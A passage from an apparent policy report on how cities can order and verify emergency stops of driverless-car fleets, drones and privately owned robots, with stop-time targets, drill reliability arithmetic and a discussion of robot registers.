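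| Driverless-car fleet | Emergency-management director requests the stop; the company's duty manager orders it | 95% parked clear of emergency routes within 10 minutes |
| Drone approaching a stadium | Certified operator at the controls | Under police control or coming down within 45 seconds of detection |

A stop counts only when a person or a camera outside the robot confirms it, not when the company reports that it has sent the command. For a fleet of cars, officers can check a random sample.

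The inventory comes first because Smith and colleagues found that participants in RAND's exercise wanted to stop selected machines but did not know how. The two-minute target for a car is ambitious, given that dispatchers' calls to Waymo averaged nearly six minutes during the San Francisco blackout. The target for the drone is 45 seconds because it would reach the stands in 50, and there must be room for it to fall before it gets there.

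Drills should measure each step as well as the total time. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, adapt methods from reliability engineering to estimate how well a response system will perform. Suppose the company answers in time in 95% of drills, verifies the caller in 95%, finds the right car in 90% and stops it in 90%. If the steps are independent, the whole response works in

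0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 73%

of cases. A perfect phone line would raise this to only 77%, whereas a stop command that worked 99% of the time would raise it to 80%. The city should then press the company to improve the command before paying for more phone lines.

A few successful drills prove little, as with the Leonidas demonstration. Short tests of a single step, such as calling the company's night number, are easy enough to repeat every week and would reveal many failures between full drills.

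The plan's largest gap is robots that individuals own, such as a humanoid bought online, because they would not appear on a list of fleets. A register like China's could fill the gap, but the government would also learn who keeps a robot at home. A city could get most of the benefit without buyers' names by asking sellers how many of each model they have delivered there and printing stop cards for the most common ones.
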